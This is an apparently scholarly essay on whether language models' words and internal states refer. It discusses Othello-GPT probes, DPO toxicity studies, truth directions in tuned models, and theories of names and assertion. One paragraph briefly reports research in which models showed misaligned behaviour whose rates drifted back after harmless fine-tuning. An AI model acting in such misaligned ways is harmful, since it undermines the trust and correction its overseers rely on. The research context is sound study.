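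Better prediction also means better compression. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, a suitable program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. Raising the probability of "Canberra" from 0.5 to 0.9 shortens its encoding from 1 bit to about 0.15. When the text comes from a structured source, the shortest encoding separates the causes that produced the text, such as a fact about Australia and the writer's choice of words.

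Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite the Information Bottleneck principle, on which a network learns a summary T of its input X by minimizing

I(X;T) − λ I(T;Y).

Here I is mutual information, Y is the output to be predicted, and λ sets the weight of prediction relative to compression. The principle describes an ideal, and real networks may not follow it. *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) found that networks with a common type of unit can learn well without a distinct compression phase.

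Training may also fail to find the efficient solution. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* follows two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus, through saved copies from pre-training, and describes models switching back and forth between a "parrot" mode and a more general one. Small models may move to the general mode slowly or stay in the parrot mode, and large models show the same instability on harder tasks. Pressure towards compression is therefore a reason to look for states that track the world, but it isn't evidence that a given model has them.

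A writer's mistakes also affect the text, so a model that predicts well has to track signs that the writer is misinformed as well as facts such as a country's real capital. The argument from pre-training is stronger in domains where the facts strictly limit what anyone can write.

To support his doubts about next-token prediction, Grindrod imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions stand for nothing, and expects that it would still predict the language well. This shows that good prediction isn't enough for reference. But in his example only the rules for producing the text determine what it contains, which leaves open what a model would learn if something outside language also constrained the text, as it does in game records.

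### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in written records of games. The four central squares are full at the start, so the records use 60 tokens, one for each remaining square. The researchers didn't give the network the rules or any information about a board.

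One version learned from 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with about 93% for an untrained network. To check whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with one of the opening moves. When they tested it on games with every opening, including that one, its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

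They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activity, got more than 20% of the squares wrong. A more flexible probe got 1.7% wrong. On an untrained network the flexible probe got 26.2% wrong, so its low error rate depended mostly on what the network had learned in training.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also intervened. They changed the network's activity until the probe read one square differently, then compared the predicted moves with the moves legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Even for altered boards that no legal game could reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

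In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probe had done badly because the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99% of the time in the later layers. Adding a simple vector to the network's activity could change its representation of a disc from "yours" to "mine", and the predicted moves changed to match.

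Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training produced and kept these states because they helped the network predict legal moves, which gave them the function of carrying information about the board. The evidence that the states carry this information and affect the output is better than the corresponding evidence for any fact about capitals. However, the 20 million random games involved no physical board or discs. The network's states could be about positions in Othello, much as a chess problem can be about a position that nobody has set up, but that is very different from referring to a city. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are special because they have fixed pieces and positions, and rules that determine what counts as success.

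### How well the world model holds up

In a later study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network treats two sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board, and differently when they lead to different boards. A network trained on random Othello games did very well, but one trained on championship games did much worse, even though both almost always predicted legal moves. Random play probably helps because it exposes the network to more varied positions.

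Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always gave legal turns, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the outputs contained streets that could not exist. The networks also failed much more often when a journey included detours. A network can therefore predict its usual data well without a coherent model of what produced the data.

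*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Othello-GPT works out the state of the board through many narrow rules, each covering only certain moves and squares. The model could still represent the board, since the rules could together have the function of tracking it, as long as training kept them because they track it.

Another result raises more doubt about what the states represent. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that were trained on Othello moves and then fine-tuned to output the whole board. The boards they produced were often wrong, yet allowed the same next moves as the true board. Li and colleagues' probes show that a network can carry information about individual squares, but training on prediction reinforces that information only to the extent that it affects which moves are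 legal. The states' function may therefore be to track the features of the position that determine the legal moves, not the position as a whole.

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog post, Kryszak proposes a test of abstraction that helps show the difference. In his thought experiment, the moves in a chess-like game leave the white pieces in the shape of a heart, and someone asks a model whether the players are more likely than average to marry. A model that tracked only what matters for legal moves might have no state for the shape, even though it could play without mistakes.

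### Tasks set by a prompt

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that examples in a prompt can also set a task that concerns the world. Their example, pairing colour words with numerical codes, comes from Patel and Pavlick (2022), who found that GPT-3 did it well. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that a model may respond by searching for the task that the examples illustrate. They cite von Oswald and colleagues (2024), who showed that networks trained to predict sequences can develop a form of gradient descent that runs while they process an input. If the task is about colours, the patterns of activity that this search favours would succeed or fail according to facts about colours.

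Cojocariu replies that learning from a prompt is even more clearly confined to language than fine-tuning or pre-training. A more specific problem is that nobody scores the model's answer. If the model gives the wrong code for "cyan", it will process the same prompt the same way next time. The examples in the prompt do set a standard, but meeting that standard doesn't cause the model to keep any state. If anything here has a function, it is more plausibly the general mechanism for learning tasks from prompts, which pre-training kept because it helped to predict text.

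### What changes inside a tuned model

If tuning gives states new functions, we might expect to see a difference inside the network. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for one in a version of GPT-2 that they made less toxic with DPO. Before tuning, they found vectors in the model that promoted insults and swear words. They then tuned it on about 24,000 pairs, each with a toxic continuation and a harmless one, and its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

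Tuning hardly changed the toxic vectors. The cosine similarity between the vectors before and after tuning was above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Tuning instead made small changes across many layers, which together moved the activity away from the regions that switch these vectors on. When Lee and colleagues strengthened the connections that activate just seven of the vectors, the score rose back to 0.458.

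This is good evidence that DPO can change how a model uses its states without changing the states much. In this case, the states remained after tuning even though the preferences counted against their effects. But toxicity depends on which words the model produces, and a preference for accurate answers might work differently.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions in several families, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They gave each model true and false statements and found a direction in its activity that separated the two. This direction was very similar before and after post-training. Pushing a post-trained model's activity along the direction found in its base model also changed whether it judged a statement true.

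Post-training also left facts stored in much the same places in the network, although it adapted some of the base model's representations of them and added new ones. But the direction linked to refusing a request changed considerably, and the base model's version had only a limited effect in the post-trained model. This makes sense, since pre-training gives a model plenty of practice with true and false statements but much less reason to refuse a user's request.

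Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that tuning can add a state related to truth in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2, a small Google model, by learning one set of features to describe the activity of both. Earlier work of this kind had mistaken some shared features for new ones. After correcting for this, they still found features specific to the chat model, including one for false information. Tuning may not have added a new way of tracking facts, though, because this feature might combine fact-tracking states from pre-training with a new tendency to point out falsehoods.

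These comparisons also can't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning when the tuned model has been instruction-tuned too. Researchers need to look inside the base model, not just test its answers. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in a model's pre-training and tested them on 18 datasets. Some improvements from further pre-training showed only after fine-tuning, so a base model that answers badly may already have the internal states that a good answer needs.

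The stability of the truth direction supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that predicting text can produce states that track more than wording, but it also complicates their case for preference fine-tuning. If those states already had the function of tracking facts, fine-tuning did not make them refer. Otherwise, fine-tuning must have given them that function while leaving their direction nearly unchanged. That is possible if a state's function depends on its history or its receiver, but comparing the models before and after fine-tuning can't confirm it.

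### The same weights from pre-training alone

To separate the effects of the two stages, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models with exactly the same parameters. The first went through pre-training and post-training. The second went through only pre-training and arrived at the same parameters by an extraordinary coincidence. Unlike the randomly initialized duplicate, the second model has a history of learning from text.

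On their account, the second model has only the reference that pre-training can provide. If the state that produces "Canberra" got its function from predicting text, both models refer to the city. If the state got its function only from preferences for accurate answers, the first model refers to Canberra and the second does not, though both give the same answer in the same way. The second model's match with the first is irrelevant, because that match played no part in shaping the second model's states.

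In this case, what the second model's states refer to depends on how far one accepts the argument from pre-training. Someone who rejects the argument has to say that none of those states refer to anything outside language. Someone who accepts it only for games can say that the second model refers to a position in Othello but not to a capital city. Someone who accepts it widely will think that preference fine-tuning adds little, except on topics where tracking the facts did not help the model predict text.

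Distillation, a common practice, produces a similar case without the coincidence. Developers train a small model to reproduce text written by a larger, tuned model. The small model only learns to predict tokens, but some of those tokens are in its training data because raters preferred accurate answers from the larger model. The raters' standard is therefore part of the small model's history, although the states it selected were in the larger model. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, the small model's states need their own function, and the most direct candidate is matching the larger model's text.

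### An experiment to tell the stages apart

Researchers could use both probes and interventions to find a state in a base model that tracks capitals. They would then make three copies of the model and apply DPO to each with the same number of preference pairs. One copy would learn from pairs about capitals, with labels from a checked source. Another would learn from equally well-checked pairs about chemistry. The third would learn from the same pairs about capitals as the first, but with the more famous city always preferred. The researchers would then alter the state that tracks capitals in each copy and measure how much the answers changed for countries that had not appeared in any pair.

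If tuning only switches a model into a general habit of answering truthfully, the internal state's influence should rise about as much after training on the chemistry pairs as after training on the accurate pairs about capitals. If tuning strengthens the state because it tracks capitals, the rise should come mainly after the accurate capitals pairs. The copy trained to prefer famous cities would show whether training on the topic alone produces the same rise.

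Tuning at different points in pre-training would show whether the state has to exist before tuning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. Reinforcement learning improved the model's reasoning even when applied very early in pre-training, and it often matched the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. A similar test with capitals would need a copy that has learned the facts in particular wordings but has no common state for them yet. The copy must already know the facts because preference pairs about France can't teach a model that Canberra is a capital. If a common state then formed during tuning for accuracy, but not in a copy tuned for style, that would be strong evidence that tuning gave the state its function.

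If a state exists before tuning, we still need to test whether its accuracy keeps it from fading. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that the effects of tuning can fade. It compared 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their pre-training text contained about AI. Post-training reduced the resulting differences in rates of misaligned behaviour, but further, harmless fine-tuning moved the models back towards their earlier rates. The experiments measured behaviour, not internal states.

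To apply this to capitals, researchers could train two copies of the tuned model further on unrelated text and give only one of them occasional preference pairs about capitals. If the capital state kept its influence in that copy but lost it in the other, rewards for accuracy would be part of the reason it persisted. If it kept the same influence in both, pre-training would remain the better explanation for its presence, and tuning might only have led the model to use it.

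## Getting from internal states to words that refer

A state inside a model could have the function of tracking Canberra even if the word "Canberra" in the model's output referred to nothing without a reader. Coelho Mollo and Millière connect the state to the word through causation. Their claim covers both the contents of internal states and "the meaning of the outputs they causally contribute to producing".

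### Why causing the word is not enough

A test based only on causation would include the wrong states. Suppose a tuned model retains an association from pre-training between "Australia" and "Canberra", whose only function is to predict text. The model also has a state whose function is to track whether raters will approve of a plain, confident answer. When this state is active, the model outputs "The capital of Australia is Canberra". When researchers suppress it, the model outputs "I'm not certain, but it may be Canberra".

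The approval state has a world-involving function and helps cause the sentence, but the sentence clearly doesn't refer to raters' approval. So a sentence doesn't always refer to what the states that help cause it are about. The approval state also does nothing to connect the word "Canberra" to the city.

The state's content therefore also has to match what the word conventionally means. A state that tracks which of two cities is the capital doesn't quite match the name "Canberra", because it is about being a capital and would also help produce "Warsaw" in answer to a question about Poland. The state has to be about Canberra in particular, perhaps one that is active in questions about the city's lake and climate as well as its parliament.

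Requiring a match with convention may make it harder to justify requiring a grounded state as well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell elms from beeches. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", what she says is false, because "beech" still refers to beeches when she uses it. The conventions of her language determine what the word refers to, whatever is in her head. If the same is true of a language model, its words may refer to things without a grounded state behind them.

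### Reference through a word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student, Luke, who first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from one sentence, which wrongly credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts the claim to a friend. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. Luke's text is still a false claim about Peano. If ants traced the same sentence in sand, their marks would not refer to anyone.

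The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. This is Saul Kripke's picture of reference, which *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes as a chain of communication. Someone gives a thing a name, others pick it up, and a speaker at the end of the chain can refer to the thing even if they are radically wrong about it.

Now suppose a language model trains on the sentence that Luke read and then outputs it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's input was more than bare form, because the word "Peano" already had a history of referring to Peano. If the model belongs to the relevant linguistic community, its word refers to him too. They don't claim to have shown that it belongs, but they think the ordinary way chatbots converse is some evidence that it does. They also leave open whether the model itself refers, as a speaker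 does. Steffen Koch goes further and, as Rhee reports, argues that names and some related terms in a model's output inherit their reference from the training data.

A printed encyclopaedia has no internal states with the function of tracking uranium, but the word "uranium" on its pages refers to uranium even when nobody is reading it. This is intrinsic meaning by Coelho Mollo and Millière's own definition, because it depends on a source and not on a reader. A model's words might have intrinsic meaning in the same way, even without preference fine-tuning.

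### How a new sentence can inherit its meaning

A language model produces new sentences, whereas an encyclopaedia only reproduces what its authors wrote. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) try to explain how these new sentences could inherit their meaning. They call a word or sentence basically meaningful if an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions produces it, and derivatively meaningful if it gets its meaning from such an original. For example, if the wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a broken photocopier, the accidental copies still refer to Shakespeare.

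Lederman and Mahowald next consider a program that copies single words at random from human texts. Each "Shakespeare" it produces refers to the poet. But if it outputs "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words are in that order only by luck. For a sentence to be meaningful, something other than luck must connect its words. Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model provides this connection if its output is intelligible *because* its training text was. Language models seem to meet this condition, since they nearly always produce intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. False sentences such as "Shakespeare was born in 2023" count as intelligible too.

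Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from two other theories. He argues that philosophers have been asking whether models meet the conditions for having meaningful mental states, when they should ask whether models meet the conditions for using a public language.

The first theory comes from Gareth Evans, who held that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers deal with the bearer directly and can add to the information. Consumers only draw on it, as everyone alive does with "Aristotle", but they still use the name to refer to its bearer. Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of every name they use. As evidence that they have stored the right information, he cites studies in which models such as GPT-2 did well at recognizing that "Barbara" names a person and "NHS" an organization. This evidence is rather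 weak, because a model can recognize that "Barbara" names a person without distinguishing one Barbara from another. He also mentions the detailed answers that models give about well-known people, which are better evidence.

The second is Ruth Millikan's theory of public language. It holds that words are conventions that people keep reproducing because they benefit both speaker and hearer. A use of a word is meaningful if that benefit is part of the reason someone or something reproduced it. The ants' sentence does not meet this condition because it is a coincidence. Grindrod argues that a language model does meet it, because pre-training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use each word, but he concedes that this is an unusual, non-human way to do so.

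With preference fine-tuning, the model's words could come to refer in a less unusual way. A rater is a kind of hearer, and her preference for a response that told her something true helps explain why the model keeps using those words, much as hearers' reactions explain why people keep using theirs. Grindrod doesn't make this argument, and his account doesn't need it, but this is where tuning would matter most to a theory of public language.

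### Whether a model stands in the chain

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's argument. The essay argues that training uses internet posts as data about sequences of words, not as sentences about anybody. Someone could similarly count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, and what Kant meant would make no difference to the count. The essay therefore concludes that no chain of communication runs through the model.

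The photocopier is a good reply to this, because its copies refer even though it responds only to patterns of ink. Lederman and Mahowald make the general point that a process's low-level workings don't matter as long as it preserves the right features of the original. Training a language model preserves much of what an author wrote about Peano, whereas counting how often the author used "and" destroys nearly all of it. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of its own workings, which are admittedly not based on introspection.

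A more serious difficulty is that Kripke required each speaker to *intend* to use the name for the same thing as the person she got it from. Without this requirement, someone who named her dog after Fidel Castro would refer to the Cuban leader whenever she called the dog. Evans also required an intention, because when a name has several bearers, something must determine which naming practice the speaker is using. Grindrod drops the requirement and suggests that later conversation might determine the practice instead.

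A drawback of this solution is that it can make a word's meaning depend partly on a reader. Suppose a model outputs "Paris is lovely in spring", and the user replies that she has never been to Texas. Her reply would then help to determine which Paris the model's word referred to. The model's internal states offer a better solution. If the state behind "Paris" is also active in sentences about the Louvre, the word refers to the French city before anyone replies. Even a theory that bases reference on the history of names could use the model's states to select one history from several.

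Chains of use may also make reference too easy. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, imagines a model that has learned from its training only that capital letters often follow full stops. This model has the same causal connection to human texts as a good model. That is clearly a bad result for a causal account of understanding, which is Søgaard's topic. It is less damaging for a causal account of reference, because the model's sentences would already lack meaning by Lederman and Mahowald's test, though its single words would not.

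*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to the intentions of the model's designers instead of to a chain. In one example, a father and son both called Samuel share an email account, and their bank sends an automatic message to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank had either man in mind, but the name still refers to one of them because the people who set up the system intended its messages to reach particular customers. Similarly, a thermostat that displays the temperature states a truth without having any intentions. On this view, the names in ChatGPT's output refer because its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers, and succeeded.

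A case from Lederman and Mahowald counts against this. Two teams build the same language model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot. If designers' intentions alone made output meaningful, the same output would be meaningful from the second team's model and meaningless from the first's, which seems odd. The bank's message also has a better claim to refer than ChatGPT's output, because the father filled in a form that linked "Samuel" to himself, while no designer has linked most of the names ChatGPT uses to their bearers. Those links come from the training text, and the essay itself accepts that a model must learn from text that people wrote intentionally.

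### Words that are not names

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept a version of Mandelkern and Linzen's claim only for names and perhaps words for natural kinds, such as "water". The history of "Peano" leads back to a man, but that of "democracy" leads only to concepts that people use to organize what they know, not to anything that anyone could have pointed at. "Here", "now" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, so it is unclear what place a language model's "here" could pick out. Baggio and Murphy make the same criticism of Coelho Mollo and Millière.

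It applies to them less directly. Being a capital is a legal and political status, closer to democracy than to water, so the sentence about Canberra goes beyond what Baggio and Murphy allow. A theory based on selected functions has no special difficulty explaining it, because training can favour an internal state that tracks which cities have that status, even though nobody ever named the status by pointing to it. "Here" is harder for both kinds of theory to explain, because preferences for accurate answers rarely depend on where a model is.

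Baggio and Murphy also follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson in holding that only people refer, not words. Yet they want readers to be able to call a model's biography of Peano false, and not merely false under someone's interpretation. They suggest that the characters a model simulates, rather than the model itself, might count as members of a linguistic community. That would not solve the problem, since a simulated biographer's use of "Peano" also needs a connection to Peano.

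### Names that a model has just invented

A newly invented name has no earlier uses from which a model could inherit its referent. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It produced the name "Marion Starlight" and wrote that this person played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. They also describe a harder task, in which a model draws a picture out of typed characters, then names and describes its parts, which nobody could have referred to before the model drew them.

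They consider four ways in which human intentions might give the new name its reference.

- *Raters.* They reply that models without RLHF also produce apparently meaningful text, and they expect that such models could do the naming task well enough too.
- *Designers.* The case of the two teams counts against this.
- *The user who wrote the prompt.* But the same prompt could come from a random process, and the name would still seem to refer.
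- *Readers.* If a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and gave it only on nights before rain, a listener could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not be an English word.

Their reply about raters doesn't address Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, which depends on what training selected, not on what raters intended. A model's text seems meaningful without RLHF, but so does the ants' trail, so seeming meaningful isn't enough to show that the model's words refer.

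Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest solution is that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. They don't claim outright that it does, but they say this follows more easily from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. To explain behaviour well, the attributions have to be accurate, cover many situations and be easy to apply. Accepting this solution means attributing attitudes to the model, which is a much stronger claim than that its words refer.

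Internal states offer a simpler solution. Suppose the state that usually helps to produce "Robespierre" is active when the model produces "Marion Starlight", and then guides the biography. The name could then refer to whatever that state is about. Because there is no convention for the name to match, the state's role in introducing it has to replace the requirement of a match in this case.

The description alone doesn't settle whether "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, because Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the committee and died with him. Researchers could replace the model's internal state for Robespierre with one for Danton and see whether the model then described Danton's life under the same name. If the model had no such state and just added one plausible revolutionary detail after another, the name might not refer to anyone.

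The picture is more difficult, because no state can have a history of tracking something that didn't exist during training. But a honeybee can direct others to a meadow that no bee has danced about before, because natural selection favoured a general correspondence between dances and places. Training may likewise have favoured a general way of keeping track of whatever items a text introduces.

### Where the argument from tuning belongs

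Søgaard sorts the debate by three questions: whether language models in general can refer or only chatbots tuned on feedback, whether models grasp only relations between words or also relations between words and the world, and whether internal structure or outside causes are responsible. He finds defenders for five of the sixteen possible combinations. Bender and Koller think models have only syntax. Others think models can draw inferences between expressions but can't refer. Some think models can also refer because their internal structure resembles the world. Others, including Mandelkern and Linzen, and Koch, in his classification, think models can refer because they belong to a chain of communication. He places Coelho Mollo and Millière, along with Patrick Butlin, among those who think only chatbots can refer.

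The classification fits their 2023 preprint, which Søgaard cites, better than the published article, where they allow that predicting text may sometimes be enough. The classification also separates inner structure from outside causes, but their argument depends on both a state inside the model and a history that gave that state a function. Søgaard himself argues that models' words refer with or without tuning, partly through internal structure, which suits colour words, and partly through chains of use, which suit names.

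He calls the restriction to chatbots absurd. If a model were already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning changed none of its parameters, the restriction would imply that the tuned model refers and the original doesn't, although they are identical. Once people had shared copies of both online, some copies would refer and others wouldn't. But Coelho Mollo and Millière don't have to accept this result. If tuning changed nothing, rewards for accuracy don't explain why the tuned model has any of its internal states, so both models have whatever reference the original had. They do accept that identical models can differ in reference when their histories really differ. This is less strange than it sounds, since two banknotes can be physically identical even if only one came from the mint.

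The accounts agree about "Paris" more than about the other two cases.

| What gives the word its reference | "Paris" from a tuned model | "Marion Starlight" | "Paris" in a sentence from an untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state with a selected function (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Yes, if such a state is about Paris and helps produce the word | Perhaps, through a state about Robespierre | Only if predicting text gave the state its function |
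| The history of the name (Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch) | Yes, if the model belongs to the chain | No, since the name has no history | Yes, on the same condition |
| A public practice or convention (Grindrod) | Yes | No, since nobody has used the name before | Yes |
| Inheritance from human text (Lederman and Mahowald) | Yes | Not by inheritance alone | Yes |
| Designers' intentions (*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*) | Yes | Perhaps, if the intentions are general enough | Depends on what the designers built it for |

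Tuning is decisive only if a state about Paris got its function from preferences for accuracy and the word "Paris" has no other source of reference. On any of the three accounts based on public language, the word already referred before tuning. The argument from preference fine-tuning may still explain why a *state* is about Paris, but on those accounts we don't need it to explain why the word refers.

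### From referring to asserting

Tuning matters more to whether a model can assert anything than to whether its words refer. A thermostat's display can be true without the thermostat asserting it. In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. They conclude that a model with only pre-training fails the first requirement, and that a model tuned for correctness may meet the first but still fails the second.

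Their first requirement is close to what Coelho Mollo and Millière think tuning can provide. The second is harder to meet through tuning. A rater's rejection changes the model, but a user who catches a chatbot in a falsehood usually can't impose anything on it like the loss of trust a person would suffer. A company may still assert something *through* its chatbot, as the bank does through its automatic message, and the company then faces the sanctions.

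### Search, memory and tools

When a language model works with search, memory and tools, the content could belong to the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use over time. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may get their contents from different histories.

In Williams's example, Poland has moved its capital to Kraków. The model's parameters still make "Warsaw" the more likely answer, but the model searches, finds a news report and outputs "Kraków". The reporter's sentence already refers to the city. If the model merely copies the name, its output can inherit that reference, as a photocopy of the report would, and the internal state that produces the output may have only the function of tracking the content of the retrieved page.

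Developers could instead train the whole loop, including when to search and which pages to trust, on whether the final answer is true. A state that favours reliable pages would then persist because it helps the system get facts about Poland right. That state would still be about the reliability of pages, and the loop as a whole might have the function of tracking Poland's capital even though no single component did. If the developers later replaced the search engine with one that ranks pages by popularity, the model's states would keep the functions that training gave them, but the truth about Poland may have played no part in the new engine's history.
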